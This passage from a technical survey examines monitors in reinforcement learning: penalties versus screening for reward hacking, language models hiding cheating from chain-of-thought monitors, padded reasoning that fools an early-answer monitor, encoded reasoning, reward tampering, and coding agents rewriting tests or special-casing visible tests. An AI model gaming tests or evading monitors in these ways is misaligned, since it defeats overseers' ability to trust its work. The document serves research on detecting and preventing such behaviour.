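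In this case a monitor did change behaviour. The original problem was also easy to notice because the stuck agents had low totals, whereas reward hacking is harder to notice because it produces high ones.

### Penalty size on the highway

In their driving task, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues wanted a car that avoids collisions, drives fast and prefers the right lane. They included a penalty, p_left, for staying out of the right lane for ten steps in a row. A separate formula, used only for evaluation, requires the car to start a 15-step stretch in the right lane within the first 85 steps.

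The agents were tested on 100 episodes after every 100,000 steps of training. They improved with every value of p_left tested. Agents trained with lower values, which presumably mean heavier penalties, satisfied the evaluation formula more often.

The evaluation formula could have detected an agent that had improved only its score. A car can avoid the penalty by entering the right lane for one step in every ten, but it will then never stay there for 15 steps in a row. The result is therefore evidence that the penalty changed how the car drove, though weaker evidence than a fully independent test would give. Both formulas define being in the right lane as having a lateral position above 0.6, so an agent that exploited an error in the position reading would satisfy both.

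### Penalties and screening for a language model

*Steering RL Training*, a study of ways to prevent reward hacking, examines this question using Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained the model on 992 programming problems. They told it in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, and the model could overwrite this function with its own version. The training algorithm compared 16 responses to each problem and reinforced those that received higher rewards than the others.

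Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 training steps with no countermeasure, it exploited the loophole in 79% of its responses to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but overwrote the function anyway. The researchers varied the function's name in these tests, so the model hadn't just memorised the name from training.

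They then tried two ways of using a monitor. A penalty subtracted as much reward from a flagged response as a correct solution would earn. Screening dropped flagged responses from the update. They tested both methods with five monitors:

- an exact check, which ran the real tests;
- the same check with enough verdicts flipped to make it 90% accurate;
- the same check at 70% accuracy;
- a probe on the model's activations;
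- Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model, acting as a judge.

Each method had 15 training runs, with three random seeds for each monitor. After every run, the researchers measured hacking with the real tests, whichever monitor they had used in training.

With the exact check, penalties reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both groups of models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. The hacks that remained after screening are also surprising, because no hack had contributed to an update. The researchers point out that responses that solved the problem but also overwrote the function had stayed in the training data. These responses became more common, and some hacks appeared along with them.

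With less accurate monitors, penalties worked better than screening. Only one of the 15 penalty runs ended with more than 20% hacking, compared with four of the screening runs. The probe classified only 80% of responses correctly during training, yet penalties based on it reduced hacking to 0%. With the same probe used for screening, the model learned to hack in one run in three. The judge's accuracy fell to about 50%, mostly because of false alarms; it still caught 85 to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection, but the model learned to hack in two of the three runs that used the judge for screening.

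One likely reason is that screening discards the hacks that the monitor catches without penalising them, and the hacks it misses still receive full reward. False alarms also remove honest responses, which gives each missed hack more influence on the update. A penalty, by contrast, trains the model away from the hacks that the monitor catches.

In one screening run with the judge, the model's responses grew to over 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The judge was less accurate on long responses and began flagging almost everything. It missed a few hacks, and soon nearly all the unflagged responses were hacks. The model may have learned to evade the judge. In the runs that ended in hacking, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last ten steps, while it changed little in the other runs. The researchers say there were too few runs to establish the cause.

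Inaccurate monitors also made the models worse at coding. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A penalty applies to the whole response, so a false alarm discourages the good code in it as well.

This study is the clearest evidence here that a monitor in the reward can change a language model's behaviour, because the real tests confirm the improvement. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew about the loophole and could check for it exactly, and they had turned off the model's reasoning mode, so it had no chain of thought in which to hide its intentions.

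### How large a penalty must be

A simple calculation helps to explain when a penalty works. It is an illustration, not part of the study. Suppose a successful solution earns 1, a flagged response loses L, and the monitor is right with probability a on hacks and honest attempts alike. A hack always passes the tests, while an honest attempt passes with probability p. The average rewards are

hack: 1 − La

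honest attempt: p − L(1 − a)

Honesty therefore earns more on average when

p > 1 − L(2a − 1)

The table shows how often honest attempts must succeed to earn more than hacking, and the penalty at which they earn more even if they almost never succeed.

| Monitor accuracy | Success rate needed, L = 1 | Success rate needed, L = 4/3 | Penalty at which any success rate is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | any | 1.25 |
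| 70% | 0.6 | 0.47 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | none |

The penalty in *Steering RL Training* equals the reward for a correct solution, so L is 1. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about 20% of the training problems. With a 90% accurate monitor, that solve rate puts the model at the threshold, and one of the three runs learned to hack.

The researchers explain that run with a similar calculation. A correct solution earned 3 and good formatting earned 0.5. A missed hack earned the full 3.5, while the penalty of 3 left a caught hack with 0.5, so hacks earned 0.8 on average. A wrong answer that the monitor didn't flag earned only 0.5, so training favoured hacks over wrong answers. Raising the penalty to 4 would have lowered the average for a hack to −0.1. This corresponds to an L of 4/3, at which the simple calculation also favours honesty. The researchers warn that a larger penalty would probably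 reduce coding ability further, because each false alarm would take away more reward.

The calculation fails for the 70% accurate monitor. It predicts that hacking should earn more reward than honest attempts until the model solves 60% of the problems honestly, yet none of the three penalty runs with that monitor ended with more than 20% hacking. With so few runs, this may be luck. Random penalties may instead slow all learning, including learning to hack. That would fit the loss of coding ability, and it would mean that a longer run might still end in hacking.

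Accuracy is also a poor summary of a monitor, because it combines missed hacks with false alarms. If the monitor catches a share r of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, the condition becomes

p > 1 − L(r − f)

The effect of false alarms also depends on which responses receive them. In tests before training, the judge was 67% accurate at identifying hacks, but 84% accurate when attempted hacks were counted too. Many of its false alarms were therefore probably for responses that overwrote the test function but also solved the problem. Penalising those responses discourages overwriting, which leads to hacking, but doesn't discourage ordinary solutions. A similar effect may explain why the 80% accurate probe did better than the exact check with 10% of its verdicts flipped at random. The researchers also suggest that the probe may detect early signs of hacking.

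### When a reward on reasoning conflicts with the task

Penalties on reasoning have often had worse results. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the agent kept cheating but its chain of thought no longer revealed it. A classification published in 2026 is meant to predict when this will happen. It divides the reward into a part that depends only on the model's output, which affects what the model has to work out, and a part that depends only on the text of its reasoning, which affects what it writes along the way.

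The two rewards conflict if no text that earns a high reasoning reward could describe the work needed for a high output reward. Suppose a model can pass its tests only by cheating, and a monitor penalises any mention of cheating in its reasoning. The model can then earn both rewards only by cheating without writing about it.

A reward for the model's reasoning is orthogonal to the task reward if the model can earn both while describing its work accurately. For example, a reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal to a reward for passing tests, because a model that cheats on the tests can still write "I AM GOING TO CHEAT" and earn both. The two rewards are aligned if reasoning that earns more reward also leads the model to better answers, as when a grader rewards each sound step of a proof.

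The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks, in which the model either put a backdoor (a hidden weakness) into code or kept track of a series of coin flips. Monitoring became much less effective with conflicting rewards but remained effective with orthogonal and aligned rewards. On the coin-flip task, even a length penalty was in conflict, because the model switched to abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret reliably. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment.

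A developer can use the classification to identify a reward to avoid before training, but only if they know what earns a high output reward. A penalty on writing about cheating does no harm if cheating never raises the output reward, but it conflicts with that reward if the tests have a loophole. A developer who doesn't know about the loophole will misclassify the penalty.

The classification also assumes that the model starts with readable reasoning and uses it to work out the important steps. This assumption fails for hacks that require no reasoning.

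### A low score that fits both outcomes

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested whether an agent has stopped hacking when training has made a monitor's score fall to zero. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, on simple Python problems. The reward depended on one visible test for each problem, and two hidden tests checked whether the code worked. The usual hack was to write code that just returned the answer to the visible test.

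The monitor measured how early the model settled on its answer. It cut the reasoning off at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made the model answer immediately from each point. The score was high if these answers matched the final one from early on. The idea was that a model copying an answer from the visible test can do so from the start, while a real solution takes some working out. A version that used less compute made only one cut, at 25%. In each group of eight responses to a problem, those in which the model settled earlier than average lost reward.

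The table shows the results after 120 training steps. A response counted as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, and as correct if it passed all three tests. The remaining responses failed the visible test.

| Monitor | Seed | Median score | Hacks | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| Five cuts | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
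| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One cut | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One cut | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

All six runs with this penalty had a median score of 0, but their hacking rates ranged from 9% to 94%. The mean score didn't help distinguish them either. Among the runs with one cut, the run with the most hacking had the lowest mean, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the other two.

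The models' reasoning suggests how they did this. In the second run with five cuts, all 128 test responses began with a sentence about carefully reading the test cases. Of its 120 hacks, 119 still copied the visible answer, and the opening sentence just delayed that answer until after the early cuts. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their penalty made a score of zero easy to reach, because it always favoured settling later than the rest of the group. They had also required at least 40 words of reasoning, which left room for filler.

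The early-answer penalty may still have changed behaviour in some runs. Zhou and Tao also trained three models against a probe that did not work, so those three and the model with no monitor had no effective penalty. All four ended up hacking on at least 95% of responses, while three of the six models with the early-answer penalty ended below that rate. If the penalty had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about one time in six. This evidence is too weak to establish an effect, and the three better runs still contained hacks.

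The probe failed for a different reason. It had passed a test in which it read the model's activations at the end of the code, but during training the software added a question about whether the model had answered truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes", and applied the probe there. Its score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step. These runs are weak evidence about probes in general, but they give developers a reason to check that a monitor still responds to known hacks when it runs inside the training loop.

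### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Another approach is to reward the model for reasoning that is informative about its answer, whatever that reasoning reveals. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose a reward for this that needs no examples labelled as hacks. For each problem, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The score of a response is

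log(probability of its answer after its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that answer after all 16 chains of thought)

For example, suppose that in a group of four responses, an answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the score is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. Now suppose the model gives a hacked answer with probability 0.9 whatever reasoning comes before it. The average is also 0.9, so the score is 0. A hack hidden behind unrelated reasoning therefore gets nothing from this reward.

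The score is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Anwar and colleagues divide it by the answer's length, multiply it by a constant and cap the result before adding it to the reward.

The experiments used three tasks with loopholes. A coding task rewarded solutions that passed two visible tests, with a third test hidden. A mathematics task accepted any negative number as correct. The third task was to translate theorems into Lean, a formal language for proofs, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even if it was meaningless. The policies were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and another Qwen model judged from their chain of thought whether they were exploiting the loopholes.

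| Task | Reward | Hacking | Monitor accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | task only | 95.7% | 92.5% | 3.3% |
| Coding | task and monitor | 72.0% | 28.5% | 25.4% |
| Coding | task, monitor and information | 11.9% | 88.9% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics | task only | 99.1% | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics | task and monitor | 96.9% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| Mathematics | task, monitor and information | 1.3% | 94.3% | 19.0% |
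| Lean | task only | 85.1% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Lean | task and monitor | 98.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Lean | task, monitor and information | 25.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |

Adding only the monitor's verdict to the reward reduced hacking on the coding task, barely changed it on the mathematics task and increased it on the Lean task. Monitor accuracy fell sharply on all three. Also adding the information reward greatly reduced hacking on every task, and the monitor became much more accurate.

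Despite the improvement, the models answered fewer problems correctly than models trained on the true goal without loopholes. The gap was about 7 percentage points on coding, 5 on mathematics and 11 on Lean. But developers usually can't train on the true goal, and the information reward is meant for those cases.

The rows for the task reward alone also weaken the case for keeping reasoning monitors out of training. On mathematics and Lean, the monitor was wrong about most responses even though its verdicts had never affected the reward. In many of those responses, the model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then gave a hacked answer. The classification of rewards doesn't cover this, because no reasoning reward existed to cause a conflict and giving a negative number takes no reasoning. But Anwar and colleagues hinted at the mathematics loophole in the prompt, so their result doesn't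 show how often this happens when a model finds a loophole by itself.

The information reward has limits too. Anwar and colleagues prove that a monitor that reads the reasoning can be more accurate than one that reads only the prompt by at most

√(2I)

where I is the information that the reasoning carries about whether the response is a hack. If I is 0.02, in natural-logarithm units, the gain is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. But their reward measures information about the whole answer. Reasoning could reveal which method the code will use without revealing whether the code cheats, and it would still earn the reward.

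Because the reward uses the model's own probabilities, it could also encourage reasoning that only the model can interpret. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to solve equations and rewarded it for making the monitor predict a wrong answer. One of five runs with the information reward produced heavily encoded reasoning. That run fooled the monitor and had the highest information score of all, but the model stopped solving the equations. Three other runs partly fooled the monitor, often with mistakes in the reasoning that the model ignored when it answered. The fifth didn't fool it at all. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the score from another model's probabilities, but leave this to future work.

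They also used the information reward to repair a model that had learned to hide its hacking on the coding task. They removed the task and monitor rewards and added a penalty for changing the model's answers too much. Monitor accuracy recovered to about 79%, its level before reinforcement learning, and hacking fell below its earlier level, although neither was part of the reward. Reasoning and behaviour improved together, but it is less clear why hacking fell than why monitoring improved.

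### Evidence that would settle the dispute

These results differ partly because the experiments used different models, tasks, penalties and lengths of training, and because their monitors read different things. A better experiment would train two groups of agents on the same tasks for the same number of steps, but include a monitor's score in the reward for only one group. A second monitor, held out of training, would then measure hacking in both groups.

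If the monitor changes behaviour, hacking in the first group should fall along with the number of flags and stay low as training continues. If it changes only the score, the flags should disappear while the independent check finds as much hacking as before. The outcome might change over time, so researchers should record both the flags and the results of the independent check throughout training. Zhou and Tao did not keep the scores from each step, so they could compare scores with behaviour only at the end.

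Such an experiment would need far more runs than most of these studies had. If three runs out of three avoid hacking, the true rate of hacking could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Thirty clean runs would lower that limit to about 10%. Zhou and Tao note that their own comparison would not have been statistically significant even if all three runs with one monitor had hacked and none with the other had.

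The tasks should include loopholes that the monitor's builders don't know about. In *Steering RL Training*, the researchers wrote the judge's instructions with the loophole in mind and trained the probe on examples of it. A developer can do neither for a hack they don't know about. One team could plant several loopholes and keep the checks for them secret, while another team builds the monitor and trains the agents.

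Researchers should also vary task difficulty and penalty size. If the simple calculation is right, hacking should return as tasks become harder, because honest attempts succeed less often, and a larger penalty should suppress it again. If hacking stays low on hard tasks even with an inaccurate monitor and a small penalty, something other than average reward must be preventing it. Testing at several lengths of training would show whether the cause is only slow learning.

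Zhou and Tao recommend three further improvements. Monitors being compared should put equal pressure on the model, so that a difference in results doesn't just reflect a stronger penalty. A monitor that compares two programs should run them instead of comparing their text, because two correct programs can look different. Its score should also not rely on the assumption that hacks settle on an answer early.

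In control tasks, the same experiment would take much less compute. Researchers could train hundreds of cart-pole or driving agents with different penalties and random seeds. For the highway task, they could calculate the penalty from the car's own position reading, with realistic sensor errors, and use the simulator's exact position for the final check. An agent that had learned to exploit the sensor errors would avoid the penalty but fail the final check.

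## What extra inputs disclose to the policy

An input taken from a monitor can reveal more than the developer meant to share, such as where a limit lies, how to change a sensor reading, or what a test will check. Such a disclosure is a specification leak. Whether the leak does harm depends on what the policy could already infer from its other inputs and on whether the monitor checks everything the developer wants.

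### When a monitor input adds information

If the policy already observes the gap to the car ahead and the limit is always 10 metres, the margin adds no information. It equals the gap minus 10, which a neural network can calculate in its first layer. The input may still speed up learning, because the policy doesn't have to learn the limit from rewards. But a policy trained for long enough without it could learn the same behaviour.

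The same holds for any formula with a horizon of zero if the policy receives every reading the formula uses. In the driving task of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, for example, the danger score depends on eight readings, all among the policy's twenty inputs.

A monitor input does add information if it depends on earlier events that the policy can't observe, as with the windows and budgets discussed above, or on variables that the policy doesn't receive. In the Minigrid puzzle, the policy sees only a 7×7 patch of the grid. If a monitor with access to the whole grid reported the distance to the key, the policy could find the key without seeing it, by moving in whichever direction reduced that distance. A less obvious leak occurs when a simulator gives the monitor exact values that the policy's sensors only approximate. If the policy's sensor reads 12.4 metres, but the monitor uses the exact position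 and reports a margin of 2, the policy can work out that the true gap is 12 metres, which it could not do on a real road.

A monitor's output can also disclose limits that change between episodes. Suppose the required gap is 10 metres on dry roads and 20 metres in rain, and the policy can't observe the weather. The monitor outputs the margin, which is the actual gap minus the required gap. At a gap of 15 metres, a margin of 5 means the road is dry and a margin of −5 means it is raining. Without this input, the policy must either keep 20 metres all the time or break the rule whenever it rains.

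A developer can test whether a monitor's output is redundant as an input by recording some episodes and training a small network to predict that output from the policy's other inputs. If the predictions are almost exact, the input discloses very little. If the predictions are poor, the developer should find out what the extra information is and whether it will still be available after training.

### Scores that contain the future

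A score calculated from a finished recording can contain information about later events. The car with gaps of 14, 12, 9 and 13 metres scored −1 on "always above 10 metres". If a developer attaches this final score to every step of the recording, a policy trained on it receives −1 at the first step, when the gap is still 14 metres. The policy can learn to brake whenever the score is negative, two steps before a danger it couldn't predict from its other inputs. On a real drive, nobody can calculate that score until the drive is over.

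This leak is less likely when an agent learns by acting in a simulator, because the later readings don't exist yet when it acts. It is more likely when training uses recorded episodes, and even ordinary smoothing can cause it. Suppose a program replaces each gap with the average of the previous, current and next readings. At the second step, the smoothed value is (14 + 12 + 9)/3, or about 11.7. A policy that also receives the raw readings of 14 and 12 can multiply the smoothed value by 3 to get 35, then subtract them to recover the next reading, 9.

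The sliding windows and interval scores described earlier avoid the problem because neither uses future readings. A developer can check any other score by changing the later part of a recording and recalculating the score. For example, if changing the fourth reading from 13 to 3 alters the input at the second step, that input depends on future readings.

Coding agents have found a similar leak in practice. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix real bugs. According to NIST, the US standards institute, users of the benchmark found agents searching a project's version history for information about its future state. That history can include the fix the agent has to write. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing later history, and other files that could expose the reference solution, from the model's training environments.

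### Operating just inside the limit

A precise margin helps a policy stay barely within a limit. Suppose a truck saves fuel by following the vehicle ahead closely, and the monitor requires a gap of more than 10 metres. A policy that maximises its reward will keep a measured gap of perhaps 10.1 metres. If 10 metres is safe and the sensor is exact, this is good driving. But if the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a metre, the true gap will be below 10 metres about 42% of the time. At a measured gap of 11.5 metres, that figure would be about 0.1%.

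A policy that observes the gap can learn to do this from the reward alone if the limit never changes, so removing the margin from its inputs won't prevent it. The direct remedy is to move the limit, for instance by starting the penalty at 11.5 metres.

Another remedy is to draw a new limit for each episode and keep it hidden from the agent. Suppose the limit is equally likely to fall at any point between 10 and 12 metres, each extra metre of gap reduces the agent's reward by 1 unit, and a violation reduces it by L. Shortening the gap by one metre within this range gains 1 unit but raises the chance of a violation by 50 percentage points, which lowers the expected reward by L/2. If L is greater than 2, the agent does best by keeping the full 12 metres.

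Randomising the limit works only if the policy can't find out what the limit is. If its inputs include the exact margin, then from a gap of 12 metres and a margin of 1.3 metres it can infer that today's limit is 10.7 metres and safely close to 10.8. Disclosing the margin therefore undermines the randomisation. None of the control experiments described so far tested a hidden random limit, so the case for it rests on this kind of calculation.

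A coarser signal, such as "safe" or "unsafe", discloses less at each step, but a policy with memory can still locate the limit by trying different gaps. If the limit lies somewhere in a 10-metre range, seven well-chosen verdicts narrow it down to about 8 centimetres. Coarse signals do not protect the limit if it is fixed and the policy observes the gap, because the policy will learn the limit during training anyway.

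### Following the verdict instead of its cause

A policy may also learn to act on a monitor's verdict and ignore the event that produced it. A well-known example comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on in most of the recorded frames in which the expert is braking, so the network can predict the expert's action well from the light alone. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives well.

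The hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, so the two occur together in the recordings. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that researchers also call this the latching problem, because the policy latches onto its own recent behaviour.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the observation vector in several standard control tasks and video games. For comparison, they trained other policies with random noise in place of that entry, or with the original images. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not been trained on. But those with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In the game of Pong, they predicted the expert better than the comparison policies and played worse.

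The same pattern appears in driving results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from Wang and colleagues. The results compare a policy that received the car's recent path as an extra input with one that did not.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

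A monitor's output could have the same effect as the brake light. Suppose a monitor checks that the car slows down for pedestrians, and its score rises once the expert brakes. A network that receives this score could learn to brake when the score is already high.

The problem carries over only partly to reinforcement learning. An agent that waits for the light would hit pedestrians during training and lose reward, so training would discourage the habit. One of de Haan and colleagues' remedies similarly runs candidate policies in the environment and compares their rewards. The risk remains for agents that learn from fixed recordings, and for any agent that always sees the monitor's verdict and its cause together during training. If an alarm goes off before every hazard in the simulator, a policy can earn full reward by watching only the alarm. It will then fail on a hazard that the monitor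 doesn't recognise.

Learned monitors can make the same kind of mistake. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of reward functions learned from people's choices between pairs of robot behaviours. In all three tasks tested, the learned reward relied on the wrong features, even when it was trained on many choices.

A developer can test whether a policy relies on a monitor's output by setting that input by hand and watching the policy's actions. If the car brakes on an empty road when the alarm input is switched on, the policy is responding to the alarm. The developer can also replace the monitor's values with values from a different episode, which keeps their usual range but breaks their link to the current situation. Retraining without the input shows whether the agent needs the information at all, rather than whether this particular policy uses it.

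de Haan and colleagues offer a more systematic version for imitation learning. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, then search for the subset that works best in the environment or agrees best with an expert. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, but a developer who suspects only three monitor scores would have just eight to compare. In their experiments, this worked significantly better than simply hiding random inputs during training.

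### Influencing what the monitor reads

If the reward depends on a sensor, an agent may be able to earn more by changing the sensor's reading than by doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates the reward. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

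They also give a small grid world in which an agent sees four tiles and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It earns the most by filling all four positions in its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

The incentive to manipulate the monitor's score comes from the reward, so it exists even if the score is never an input to the policy. Making the score an input could make manipulation easier, because the policy gets immediate feedback on which actions change the score.

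On the other hand, an agent that shares a sensor with the monitor has a reason to keep it working. Suppose a car could cover its distance sensor with dirt so that it always read 30 metres. If the policy uses the same sensor to decide when to brake, the car will soon crash. If the policy also has a camera, it can collect the monitor's reward and still drive by the camera. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that separate observations for the agent and the reward function strengthen the incentive to tamper. A policy that receives both a camera feed and a score from another sensor has this incentive, because spoiling the sensor affects only the score.

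Everitt and colleagues propose two defences. One is a reward that depends on the whole history of actions and observations, so that it can be withheld after suspicious behaviour. An STL formula could do a little of this, for example by requiring that the measured gap never jumps by more than 3 metres in one step. The other is a reward calculated from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from raw readings, which works only if the developer can interpret those beliefs correctly. Their analysis shows where such incentives can arise, but not how often agents act on them. They thought that the agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously.

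Language models have since done something similar in coding tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle to solve by combining some numbers into an expression equal to a target. One file held the numbers and the target, another held the test, and the models could edit both. The reward depended mainly on whether the test passed. A separate check of the arithmetic against the original puzzle served as a held-out monitor.

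Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. One of them, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, eventually cheated on 60.7% of puzzles, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. Everitt and colleagues would call this tampering with the reward function's input. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not cheat when trained the same way, but it learned to after first imitating about 15,600 solutions from another model, roughly 1.2% of which were cheats. It then cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, always by rewriting the test, which is tampering with the reward function itself.

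A developer can block both methods by running the check somewhere the agent can't reach. The Beam developers tested each solution in a separate environment. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on a small coding agent, describes a system that discards the agent's changes to the relevant test files before grading. The agent can still try to weaken a test, but the attempt doesn't affect its reward.

### Visible and hidden tests

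For a coding agent, the tests are a monitor, and letting the agent read them discloses exactly what the monitor checks. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what agents do with this information. They altered the tests of existing coding problems to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the correct answer for an input was 4, a test might require 5. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and to stop if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed the altered tests had broken the rules.

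With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of problems in which one test on a real software project had been altered. Agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognised particular test cases, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

Zhong and colleagues then compared three levels of access to the tests in these software projects. When they hid the tests, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered problems. When the agents could read the tests but not change them, their performance on those problems recovered. Read-only access greatly reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing code for particular test cases.

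This is good evidence that agents use the content of visible tests to cheat, but weaker evidence that hiding tests makes them more honest. An agent that never sees the altered test cannot know that it requires 5, so it is very unlikely to violate the instructions in that way. Most of the few solutions that still passed seem to have passed because the agents wrote code general enough to handle unexpected tests.

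Feedback on failed attempts also discloses information. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on ordinary problems from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on one set of impossible problems from 33% to 38%. Like hiding information, letting agents stop and report a faulty problem to a human reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate on that set fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. None of these comparisons involved further training, so they don't show what a model would learn from months of reward on visible tests.

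*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies larger programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, and a hidden test would use all three in one query. The written specification requires the combinations to work, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

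The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. For the coding agent Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three search methods. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected outputs for the visible tests.

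Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates it. An agent may try honestly to build a kernel and fail to make the parts work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits honest failure as well as cheating. To measure the effect of disclosure, researchers would need to compare these agents with others that never saw the visible tests.

Hidden tests can also miss cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, found three cases in which an agent used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the general problem. The tests for that problem covered too narrow a range of inputs.

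An agent can exploit a visible score without reading the tests, by trying many versions and keeping those that score highest. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which offers agents optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, compared pairs of runs under the same conditions, one with reward hacking and one without. In about 76% of pairs, the run with hacking had recorded more decisions to keep a high-scoring version. This is only a correlation, and the models that judged which runs involved hacking could read the same records. Zhao and colleagues' results are mixed. For one coding agent, always keeping the version with the best visible score was associated with the largest gap, but for another it was associated with better hidden scores than one of the alternatives.

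### One formula as input, reward and test

A monitor whose score is part of the reward is already a poor final test, and giving the score to the policy as well can make it worse. Suppose the monitor used for the reward, the policy input and the final test measures the gap only to cars in the same lane. An agent could drive along the line between two lanes, so that no car counts as ahead and the score jumps to its maximum. The agent earns more reward for doing this, the score in its input helps it find the right position, and it gets a perfect score in the final test.

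A held-out formula helps only if it gives a different result in such a case. It could measure the gap to every nearby car, or use another sensor. Changing the limit from 10 to 11 metres would not help, because the car on the line would pass that test too.

The design of SpecBench also suggests testing requirements in combination. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' evaluation formulas require the car to drive fast for 15 steps at some point and to stay in the right lane for 15 steps at some point. A car could satisfy both by driving fast in the left lane and later driving slowly in the right one. A formula that required both during the same 15 steps would catch this. That formula adds no new requirement if the developer wants both at once.

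### When disclosure is the aim

Many policies need to know the requirement because it changes from one task to the next. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained agents that receive an instruction as a formula in linear temporal logic, with a new formula in each training episode. As the agent acts, a program rewrites the formula to show what remains to be done. For example, "reach red, then green" becomes "reach green" once the agent has stood on a red square. The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing the instruction and −1 for making it impossible.

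Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal using only the current state and the rewritten formula, without remembering earlier steps in the episode. The rewritten formula thus serves as both an instruction and a memory, like the remaining specification in Donnelly and colleagues' method.

An agent can do worse when it is told only part of its instruction. In one example, an agent must choose between two rooms whose doors lock behind it. One room has a blue and a red square, and the other has a blue and a green one. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent told only its next goal, "reach blue", picks the right room half the time, while an agent told the whole instruction can always pick the right one. In the experiments, which drew on sets of up to about 10³⁹ possible tasks, agents given the whole instruction also did better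 on instructions they had never seen. Vaezipoor and colleagues found this notable because following one goal at a time is easier to learn and might have been expected to transfer better.

Sootla and colleagues similarly disclosed the remaining safety budget to their policies as an input, so that one policy could adapt to different budgets. The policy can observe the random budgets used in training, which are meant to teach it to follow whatever limit applies. A hidden random limit is instead meant to make the policy cautious about a limit it can't observe.

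Disclosure is easiest to justify when the formula states everything the developer wants. A driver should know the speed limit, because hiding it would only cause needless caution or violations. Disclosure is harder to justify when the monitor checks only a sample of what the developer wants, as software tests do, because the policy can satisfy the sample and neglect the rest. In that case, the developer can disclose the full requirement but withhold some of the checks, as Zhao and colleagues do.

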